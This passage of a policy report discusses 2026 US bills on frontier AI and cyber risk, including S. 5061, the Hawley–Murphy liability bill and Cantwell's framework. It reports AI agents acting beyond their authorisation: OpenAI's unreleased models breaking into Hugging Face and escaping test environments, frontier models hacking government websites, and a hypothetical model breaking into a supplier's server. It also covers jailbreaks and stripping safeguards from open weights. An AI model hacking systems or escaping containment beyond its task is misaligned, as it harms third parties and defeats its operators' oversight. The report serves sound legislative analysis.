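A developer that had published a model's weights couldn't use this remedy, because it couldn't withdraw them. But the fine applies only while a model "controlled by that person" is available, and the developer could argue that it no longer controlled copies on other people's computers. The fine is therefore less certain for published weights than for models the developer can still withdraw.

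Another oddity is that the fine is charged for each day the model is available without the developer "having obtained" the NSA's voluntary guidance. A developer that broke the rule could therefore owe more if the agency was slow to write its advice.

### Why a spy agency

The NSA, the main American signals intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign computers and protects the government's most sensitive networks. S. 5061 doesn't explain why the NSA should get the models first, but there are practical reasons. Congress had already written the agency's AI security centre into law, so nobody would have to build one. Its staff write and study exploits, and they can compare a model's work with classified reports on what foreign hackers can do. They also have computers designed to hold secrets. The executive order that Trump signed in June also relies on the NSA's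 director to decide which models to review.

The same skills create a conflict of interest. An agency that spies by hacking benefits from unpatched flaws, and the bill would give the NSA a tool for finding them three weeks before anyone else could buy it. The bill doesn't forbid the NSA to use Locksmith in its own operations or require the agency to delete the weights afterwards.

Federal agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. S. 5061 would make them check within 90 days whether the process can handle weaknesses in AI systems. The Director of National Intelligence would also have to report on whether the case for disclosing flaws changes if outside hackers find them faster.

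If the NSA used Locksmith to find a flaw on 12 September, any customer could find the same flaw with it from 1 October. Keeping the flaw secret would give the agency less than three weeks of exclusive use and leave American companies exposed after that. The NSA still has a conflict of interest, but it probably has less reason to hide flaws it finds through advance access than flaws only its own experts can find.

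Theft is a more serious worry. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used one of them. A central store of unreleased frontier models would be an even more attractive target than the NSA's tools were.

The bill's definition of a dangerous model also includes risks to public health, but the NSA has no special knowledge of pathogens. The Department of Energy, which tests models for nuclear risk, has no guaranteed seat on the board. Foreign customers might hesitate to buy a model that an American spy agency had held for three weeks. A civilian centre at NIST could receive the models and borrow NSA specialists for the cyber tests. That would take longer to set up, but it would keep an agency with its own use for software flaws from deciding what to tell software makers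 about them.

### Databases of incidents and flaws

S. 5061 would also create a public database of AI incidents at NIST, set up with CISA within a year. Reporting would be voluntary, and others besides the developer could report. Hugging Face could have reported the attack on its own systems, and a hospital could report a ransomware attack if it knew that the attackers had used a model. NIST would look for causes, including misuse, and publish a description that kept the affected parties anonymous unless they agreed to be named. It would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident.

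The bill's two definitions cover most of the cyber harms in this field, though some fit less clearly than others. If Locksmith broke into a supplier's server to speed up a shop's website, that would probably be a safety incident, because the model's operation had put property at risk. Theft of Locksmith's weights is harder to classify. Part of the definition of a security incident concerns information that leaks through the "operation" of an AI system, which doesn't describe a burglar copying files from a backup drive. But the rest of the definition covers an increased ability to manipulate the model, which a thief could gain by studying the weights.

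An earlier bill, S. 4230 from 2024, also has a section on the "voluntary tracking" of AI incidents, according to its text on GovInfo. But a developer has little reason to report itself voluntarily. S. 5061 would keep such a report confidential, but it gives no protection from lawsuits over the incident. Its only liability shield covers a separate programme for sharing intelligence about threats to AI companies.

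The provisions on software flaws are more modest and perhaps more urgent. CISA sponsors a programme that gives each publicly known flaw an identifying number, and NIST runs a database that describes how serious the flaws are. Both agencies would have to prepare for the surge in flaws found by AI. They would also have to start listing weaknesses in AI systems, including jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that made Locksmith attack a stranger's server could get a public entry much like a bug in a web browser. Browser makers can usually fix a bug, but publishing a jailbreak might mainly help criminals, so the bill would also require both agencies to identify weaknesses that don't suit the existing lists.

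S. 5061 relies on advice for model security, whereas the 2024 bill would have made security standards compulsory. The board would recommend ways to protect AI systems and to assess risks from employees, and the NSA would share intelligence for at least three years with companies that provide AI to the government.

S. 5061 went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026), and PRIA lists no cosponsors.

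### The bill that Cruz blocked

Warner had more support for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which he proposed with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, both Democrats. It strengthens the two main ideas of S. 5061, a board of experts and advance access. An AI Safety Board would be part of the Commerce Department, and developers would have to provide access 45 days before release, more than twice as long as under S. 5061.

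The biggest change is that incident reports would be compulsory. Frontier developers would have 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. If a gang used Locksmith to attack a hospital every two days, and officials treated the attacks as ordinary cybercrime rather than a threat to national security, it could hit about 15 hospitals before the developer's report was due, compared with perhaps two under the 72-hour deadline.

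When a report is due also depends on which event starts the clock. If the clock had started when OpenAI recognised its role in the Hugging Face attack, the company would have met even the 72-hour deadline. If it had started with the models' first unauthorised internet access in May, a 30-day report would have been due on 25 June, more than three weeks before the company understood what had happened. Starting at discovery is fairer, but it rewards companies that don't look for incidents, so a bill that did this would also have to require companies to monitor high-risk tests.

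On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz objected. Cruz said the same day that he was still working with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risk. A reasonable procedural argument for waiting is that unanimous consent would have left little opportunity to amend details such as the deadlines. But the objection left developers with no federal duty to report further break-ins while those talks continued.

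The White House preferred voluntary commitments. Trump met AI executives that same Tuesday, and they signed a commitment to "layers of controls and audits", which Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At a hearing the next day, Kim said Congress couldn't rely on voluntary commitments alone.

Warner promised to keep trying. Belmore reported on 1 October that the Senate had passed two of Warner's other bills, including one on cybersecurity in health care. Senators had evidently not yet agreed on what AI developers should have to disclose.

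### Proving that somebody meant to hack

Hawley wanted a different kind of law. On 30 September he chaired a homeland security subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents, after new disclosures that frontier models had hacked government websites as well as companies. He had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

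Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product, and that if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it’s the people who made it who should be responsible". Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, also reports that Hawley wanted product-liability standards for AI developers. Under such standards, someone hurt by a defective product doesn't have to show that the manufacturer intended harm.

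The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, covers people who enter a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That is hard to show when a company's AI agent breaks in without anyone at the company telling it to. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession, though the agents weren't employees. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the existing Act for a charge.

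Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thought that prosecutors might have a better case each time AI agents hacked someone. The first company whose agents did so could say it hadn't known they would, but that excuse would be much weaker after the third or fourth incident. This is a sensible argument about risk, but present law seems to require that a company knew about the particular break-in, not just that agents sometimes hack.

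### Who would be liable under the Hawley–Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act would close this gap by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes separate rules for operators, who run an agent, and developers, who build it.

An operator would be criminally and civilly liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. In the shop example, the owner did not know that Locksmith would enter a supplier's server, so the owner would probably not be liable. If the owner read the log, saw the break-in and ran the same job the next morning, the owner would probably be liable.

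A developer would be liable if it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. By late 2026 that knowledge would be easy to prove, because developers routinely test frontier models for hacking skills. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. For Locksmith, a court might expect software that blocks connections to any server the customer hasn't listed and alerts someone when the agent tries to get around the block.

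The test that 葉 reports, "should have known", is closer to negligence than to recklessness. Recklessness usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and took it anyway, while negligence requires only that a careful company would have noticed the risk. Before Hawley introduced his plan, Roll Call described it as liability for "reckless design", which sounds harder for a prosecutor to prove. Negligence is an ordinary basis for a lawsuit, but Murphy said that executives could go to prison, which would be a harsh penalty for it.

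Both state attorneys general and the federal government could bring cases. States could therefore still act if a president told the Justice Department not to pursue AI companies, but developers might face fifty different views of what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

OpenAI was both the developer and the operator in the Hugging Face attack. A prosecutor could point to the lack of monitoring software on those tests and to the warning signs in May. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Hawley had already called the company's conduct "reckless". The Constitution bars Congress from criminalizing past conduct, so a new law could not support charges over the July attack. The reported terms don't depend on a release, so they could cover a similar future attack involving an unreleased model. S. 5061 would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype, which was unreleased.

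The reported terms of S. 5061 include no testing or reporting duties. Before holding anyone liable, a victim would have to work out that an agent had caused the break-in and whose agent it was. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recommended that Congress require evaluations during development and internal use, and that developers preserve their agents' written reasoning. Those records would help a court as much as a safety researcher, but S. 5061 doesn't require them.

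### Objections to liability

Most Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Liability could slow American developers, but how much would depend on the safeguards courts expected. One possible safeguard, blocking an agent's connections to servers outside its task, costs little compared with training a frontier model.

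Bailey doubted that a special rule for AI agents would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology neutral, meaning that they punish the break-in regardless of the tool. But most hacking tools do what a person tells them to, so the person's intent is available as evidence. When an agent chooses to break in by itself, there may be no human intent to find.

The hardest cases would involve open-weight models. If a gang downloads Locksmith and removes its refusals, the gang is plainly the operator, but it may be in a country that won't extradite its members. The hospital would then sue the developer, and a jury would have to decide whether safeguards that a stranger could remove in an afternoon were reasonable. If the jury decided they weren't, publishing the weights of any capable model would become very risky. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had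 urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, saying the models strengthen defence and transparency, as 葉 reports. A few large verdicts could have much the same effect as a ban, although the bill doesn't contain one.

Liability might also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against searching its test records for break-ins if each discovery could lead to a prosecution. The phrase "should have known" partly addresses this problem, because a company that avoids looking can still be liable. Congress could go further by reducing penalties for developers that report an incident promptly, which would also make S. 5061's voluntary database much more useful.

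Ohm thought criminal law had a place but favoured civil remedies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and state courts can apply established principles of negligence to AI. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for damage even if their safeguards had been reasonable. In civil cases, strict liability has a clear advantage over the Hawley–Murphy test because a hospital wouldn't have to hire experts to prove what a careful AI company would have done. The developer would bear the cost of accidents that nobody knew how to prevent, and it is better placed than the hospital to learn how.

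### What the 2026 bills add

| | 2024 and 2025 bills | Additions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | S. 5061: dangerous abilities at any size. Hawley–Murphy: AI agents that hack |
| **Cyber harm** | 2024: undefined "cyber risks". 2025: some hacks count as adverse AI incidents | S. 5061: separate safety and security incidents. Hawley–Murphy: break-ins under federal hacking law |
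| **Checks before release** | 2024: the developer tests and Commerce may review. 2025: the Department of Energy tests | S. 5061: the NSA gets 21 days' access, and infrastructure operators can test. Risk Management and Security Act: 45 days' access |
| **Incident reports** | No duty | S. 5061: voluntary. Risk Management and Security Act: 30 days or 72 hours |
| **Penalty** | 2024: up to $1 million a day, and prison for defying a ban. 2025: at least $1 million a day | S. 5061: at least $100,000 a day, after a seven-day warning. Hawley–Murphy: criminal and civil liability for the hack itself |

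S. 5061 and the Hawley–Murphy bill omit the 2024 bill's power to prohibit a release, but House members have proposed something closer to it. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would establish federal oversight of frontier AI with independent evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model's shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

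## September to December 2026: whether a catastrophic-risk law should name cyberattacks

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar spent September 2026 negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risk. Cruz mentioned these talks on the day he blocked Warner's bill. The negotiators' bill had better prospects than most because Thune decided what the full Senate debated and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle it. They published no draft that month, so outsiders had to rely on anonymous aides, lobbyists and a few short statements by senators, which left open whether the bill would treat cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk.

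### A duty of care and a power to block

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The next day, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described its main parts. Developers of the most capable models would owe a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, and would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

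Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the negotiators were considering letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products. If the duty to take those steps covered hacking, the Secretary could ask the developer of Locksmith, the imaginary hacking model, how it kept ransomware gangs from subscribing. The developer might send records of its customer checks. If those seemed inadequate, auditors could pose as a gang and try to buy access.

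This would combine the 2024 bill's reliance on developers' own tests with the 2025 bill's government testing. Officials could start with the company's evidence and test only where they had doubts, which would suit an agency with few staff. A duty of care also normally continues after a product goes on sale, so the Secretary might still be able to act if criminals later found a way around Locksmith's refusals. The 2024 bill gave officials no clear power to act at that stage.

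Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether a blocked model would stay off the market during a court case. This matters for cyber risk because attackers might need only a few weeks of public access to find and use hundreds of flaws.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not agreed on a bill, so any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck", the session between an election and the start of the next Congress. Time had been short from the start because the House planned to sit for only one week before the election and the Senate for three. It was also doubtful that Trump would sign a bill, since he had said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute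 technology companies.

### How the senators described the danger

The public statements from those weeks differ in the dangers they mention.

| Speaker | Dangers mentioned | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz | "biological or nuclear threats" | Address catastrophic risks |
| Thune | "more consequential threats" | Set guardrails without slowing the United States in the AI race |
| Klobuchar | "the greatest risks posed by AI models" | Make developers work with government experts to test models |
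| A Senate aide | Design of nuclear or biological weapons, as examples | Override state laws on certain risks |
| Cantwell | "sophisticated cyberattacks" and biological or nuclear weapons | Have national laboratories test the most powerful models |

The evidence is too thin to conclude that the negotiators had left cyberattacks out and that Cantwell was objecting. Cruz's words come from a single social media post. The post also omits chemical weapons, which both 2024 proposals had included, so reading it as a complete list would mean that the negotiators had dropped those too. The aide was only giving examples, and the phrases that Thune and Klobuchar used are broad enough to include an attack on the power grid.

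Cantwell's statement doesn't reveal much about the draft either, because she was describing what "meaningful legislation" would require. Rozen's sources said Cantwell had weighed in on the bill, but she wasn't one of its negotiators, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Cruz mentioned biology and nuclear weapons in a month when most of the alarming news was about hacking. He may have named the dangers that worried him most, or he may have wanted to reassure Republicans that the bill would be narrow. Even a bill that named only those two dangers could cover some hacking through a clause on loss of control, as the 2025 bill does.

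Secrecy made all this guesswork necessary. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises the private meetings that Chuck Schumer organised for senators in 2023, but the criticism applies equally here. A hospital association or security company that wanted to argue about the word "cyber" had no text to work from.

### Two letters that cite hacking

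Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on the 2025 bill. In their letter, they cited swarms of AI agents that had broken into public websites and wrote that these incidents "have removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. They added that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported. The week before, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about the companies' products.

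The letter shows how a law can avoid the argument over whether to name cyberattacks. The 2025 bill's loss-of-control clause depends on what a model does, so the sponsors could present the bill as a response to hacking without deciding whether hacking should be listed alongside nuclear weapons. But the bill would have introduced only government testing, not a duty to prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

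The next day, a coalition of advocacy groups asked for more in a letter to Thune and Schumer, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter cites models "committing cybersecurity crimes" as a reason to require independent audits. The groups wanted the audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, which would include a prototype like OpenAI's. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards.

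Neither letter led to a vote before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would take no action on AI before its recess, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reported.

### Cantwell's framework

Cantwell published a fuller plan on 7 October, with six principles but no bill text. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would have to address "AI-enabled cyberattacks", CBRN threats, loss of human control, automated self-improvement and agents that escape secure testing environments.

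That list covers two of the three meanings of cyber risk. A gang that used Locksmith to attack a hospital would be carrying out an AI-enabled cyberattack. The clause on escaping agents closely matches what OpenAI's models did in July. Loss of control would probably cover Locksmith if it broke into a supplier's server during an ordinary job. The list doesn't mention theft of a model's weights, though NIST could treat good security as one of the safeguards developers need.

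The framework is also stricter than the 2024 bill about timing. A covered model "should not be released" until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards, a wait the 2024 bill apparently didn't require. An auditor's refusal to confirm this would have much the same effect as the refusal of a licence.

It is less clear who would test for hacking. A committee aide told Roll Call that biological and nuclear tests might need national security expertise, while private testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Hacking belongs in both groups, because testers need classified knowledge to judge whether Locksmith would help a foreign military disable American power stations, but a private laboratory could check whether it stays inside a test network. The July incidents had shown that either kind of tester would also need strict containment rules.

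Developers would have to report safety incidents. The aide mentioned both civil and criminal penalties but left them to later negotiations. Under the framework's section on "defensive AI", government and industry would work together to protect against AI-powered attacks and help state and local governments protect essential services. The 2024 bill had no such programme, although defence is the best reason for releasing a model like Locksmith.

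The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded two days later with *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026). Londono's main condition for a useful federal framework is that it be "a unifying, preemptive statute", meaning one that replaces state laws. Londono argues that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of rules to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Cruz had made a similar demand, but he also wanted "independent judges" of AI safety, which sounds closer to Cantwell's auditors than their party difference would suggest.

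### Whether cyber belongs beside CBRN

Senators who want a catastrophic-risk law to name cyberattacks mostly point to recent events. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, cites cyber disruptions and AI hacking as signs of weaknesses that could threaten the country's digital infrastructure (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, named "cyber and biorisk" together as national security challenges in a letter of 19 November.

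Supporters of naming cyberattacks in the law have strong evidence that the danger is real. AI models have broken into the systems of several organisations without anyone telling them to, and AISI has measured their hacking skills in repeated tests. The public evidence on biological weapons still seems to come more from tests and expert forecasts than from incidents. If lawmakers ranked the dangers by how much had already happened, cyberattacks would come first.

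How much damage a cyberattack could do is harder to establish. Attacks become catastrophic mainly when many organisations share a weakness. Suppose 40,000 organisations use the email server in which Locksmith finds a flaw, a self-spreading program breaks into a quarter of them before they install a fix, and each loses $200,000:

40,000 × 0.25 × $200,000 = $2 billion

In this example, the country might suffer a catastrophe even though no single victim does. If the victims include power companies in January or most of a region's hospitals, people could also die. Alstott's reason in 2023 for worrying most about biology was that a virus copies itself. The example partly answers this, because a computer worm also copies itself.

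A more recent example came in early December, when the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Banks, hospitals and software makers all rely on a few common methods of encryption, so a practical attack on one of them could expose organisations that had made no mistake. However, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

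#### Most attacks are small

Sceptics can object that nearly all cyberattacks resemble the attack on the furniture maker more than a pandemic. Victims can often recover their files from backups, and a software maker can repair the flaw that the attackers used, but nobody can bring back the dead or recall a virus that is already spreading. Sceptics can also point again to the uneventful release of GPT-5.5.

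Supporters can reply that most disease outbreaks are also small, and that a law on catastrophic risk addresses the rare exceptions. One uneventful release is also weak evidence about a rare event. If each release of a strong hacking model carried a 5% chance of disaster, a single release would pass without one 95% of the time, but ten releases would all pass without one only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

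The difference in recoverability is real, though, and is a good reason for the law to set a high bar for the severity of the cyberattacks it counts. An attack that shuts down a region's electricity for two weeks should still qualify.

#### Defenders need the same skill

A second objection is that a rule against dangerous hacking skills would also keep those skills from defenders. A hospital's software supplier needs Locksmith to find the same flaws that a gang is looking for. More than 70 companies had made a related argument when defending open-weight models.

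This objection is persuasive against a ban but much less so against a delay. If software makers get Locksmith three weeks before the public does, they can fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, and each repair lasts. Three weeks would achieve much less for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. A law could therefore name both dangers but handle them differently, giving defenders early access to models that could aid cyberattacks and giving officials the power to block models that could help design pathogens. Listing "cyber" with the other dangers, as the 2024 bill did, gives officials the same blunt choice for both.

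#### Foreign and open models

Restrictions might also help competitors more than they protect the public. Thune wanted guardrails that would not harm the country's "ability to stay ahead in the AI race", and Johnson gave a similar warning about American innovation, although neither was speaking specifically about cyberattacks.

AISI found that one of the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on hacking tests. If the government blocked Locksmith for twelve months, attackers could have a free equivalent after four to seven. For the remaining five to eight months, the block would mostly burden law-abiding customers.

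The reply is that a head start of four to seven months is still valuable if defenders have the model during that time, but blocking everyone's access wastes it. The calculation also assumes that the gap stays the same and that open-weight developers don't restrict their own models. It supports short, reviewable restrictions over indefinite ones, which a duty of care could probably accommodate better than a simple ban.

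Most of the objections concern the remedy. There is a strong case for covering severe cyberattacks in some form, since the potential damage is large and the evidence is better than for any other danger on the list. But the arguments for treating a hacking model exactly like a model that helps make pathogens are weak.

### Where to draw the threshold

A drafter who includes cyberattacks has to keep the law from covering every phishing message. The natural solution is to set a minimum level of harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one attack, but the drafter then has to define "one attack". In the email server example, each of the 10,000 break-ins cost $200,000, far below the minimum, but they would total $2 billion if officials counted them as one attack. Counting break-ins together when they exploit the same flaw in the same period would probably match what most people mean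 by a catastrophe.

Harm is also hard to predict from a test. A model that can guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen has a skill that is inherently close to catastrophic use. But Locksmith's skill can open one mailbox or shut down a city's water supply, depending on the target. Testers can't measure an attacker's ambition, so they would need a stand-in, such as whether a model can take over a well-defended industrial network without human help. Such a test might look like AISI's simulation of industrial control systems, though AISI didn't design it to set a legal limit.

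Size thresholds are a poor substitute for naming cyberattacks in the law. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the House's FRONTIER Act, the bill requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Only companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also undergo audits and publish a safety plan. If a firm with 20 employees trained Locksmith with 10^25 operations, it would fall below all of these thresholds, even if the model were very good at attacking power stations. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", as Rozen put it, which could include Locksmith if hacking were one of the capabilities that counted.

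If the law left out cyberattacks, it might not apply at all to a model that was very good at hacking but weak in biology. The remaining checks would be criminal law, lawsuits and the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409, which measure only cyber ability. Supporters of a narrow law could argue that it is sensible to reserve compulsory rules for weapons of mass destruction and leave cyberattacks to these other checks. But developers could decline the voluntary reviews, and the least careful developers would have the most reason to do so.

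### Which state laws would survive

The list of dangers in the negotiators' bill might determine both developers' duties to the federal government and which state laws they can ignore. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Suppose a state requires Locksmith's developer to report serious hacking incidents within 15 days, and a federal law allows 30. If the federal law covers cyberattacks and overrides state laws on the same risks, the developer can wait until day 30. If the federal law covers only biological and nuclear weapons, the state deadline still applies, but neither law protects a hospital in a state that has no such law.

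A company that wants one national rule has a reason to want cyberattacks named, because a federal law usually overrides state laws only on the subjects it covers. Londono's argument for a unifying statute also supports naming them. A supporter of strict cyber rules, however, might prefer that a weak federal bill leave cyberattacks out, so that states remain free to write better rules.

ARI and its coalition partners proposed a federal "floor", which would set minimum rules and let states add stronger ones. With a floor, naming cyberattacks can only add protection. Londono's objection about cost still applies, but how serious it is depends on what companies are required to do. The developer in the example could send everybody the same report on day 15 at little extra expense. Conflicting requirements would be much worse, such as one state requiring companies to keep detailed logs of what customers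 asked Locksmith and another requiring them to delete those logs for privacy.

During the autumn, opinion in Congress moved towards a federal minimum that states could exceed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues report that neither this version nor the two rival plans of that week would override stronger state laws.

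### Where things stand on 6 December 2026

Democrats won the House and Senate in November. Hickenlooper expected them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would still need four Republicans to end debate on a contested bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if every senator voted, 67 Senate votes, including eleven Republicans. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), so a strict law may well need enough support to override a veto.

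Hickok and Rotenberg note that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, and some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills. The result gives the new majority a reason to act on AI but little guidance on cyberattacks.

Senate Democrats were debating how to establish AI guardrails quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Hickenlooper, who proposed the select committee, wanted the next majority leader to have a plan for cyber and biological risk on the first day. Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, promised a joint House-Senate committee, mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers. The leadership contest was still open on 30 November. Cantwell could return as chair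 of the Commerce Committee, which would let her make her framework the committee's starting text.

#### The bills of December

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September he had warned of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would bring back the licence that senators had dropped two years earlier. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the June executive order rules out compulsory licences.

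In the House, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three plans with a Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as release, so they could have examined OpenAI's prototype before it attacked Hugging Face. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the rules would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

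#### The White House accord

The main new commitments are voluntary for now. AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

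The auditors may therefore start a month before the minimum standards exist. They could use the time to learn how each company isolates its test machines and monitors its models, since weaknesses in both allowed the July attack. But a company that ignored their advice would not be breaking any law, and the accord doesn't bind developers that haven't signed it.

#### What lapses on 3 January

According to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers. Any bill the outgoing Congress hasn't passed lapses then.

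| Proposal | Last reported step | On 3 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill (S. 2938) | Sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 | Lapses |
| S. 3952, on voluntary testing standards | Introduced by Todd Young earlier in 2026 | Lapses |
| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | Sent to the Commerce Committee in July | Lapses |
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Introduced in July | Lapses |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Blocked by Cruz on 29 September | Lapses |
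| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley–Murphy) | Announced around 1 October | Lapses if introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Announced by Schiff on 3 December | Lapses if introduced |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act (House) | FRONTIER Act revised by Trahan | Both lapse |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | Discussion draft | Nothing to lapse until introduced |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Talks at a standstill on 29 September | Nothing to lapse unless introduced |
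| Cantwell's framework | Principles published on 7 October | Not a bill |

Congress could still pass one of these proposals in the four weeks that remain, but no agreement had been reported from Cruz's lame-duck session by 6 December. Most of the sponsors would lose little if their proposals lapsed, because they can introduce the same text again in January. The Republican negotiators have more to lose, since Cruz will no longer control the committee and Thune will no longer set the Senate's schedule.
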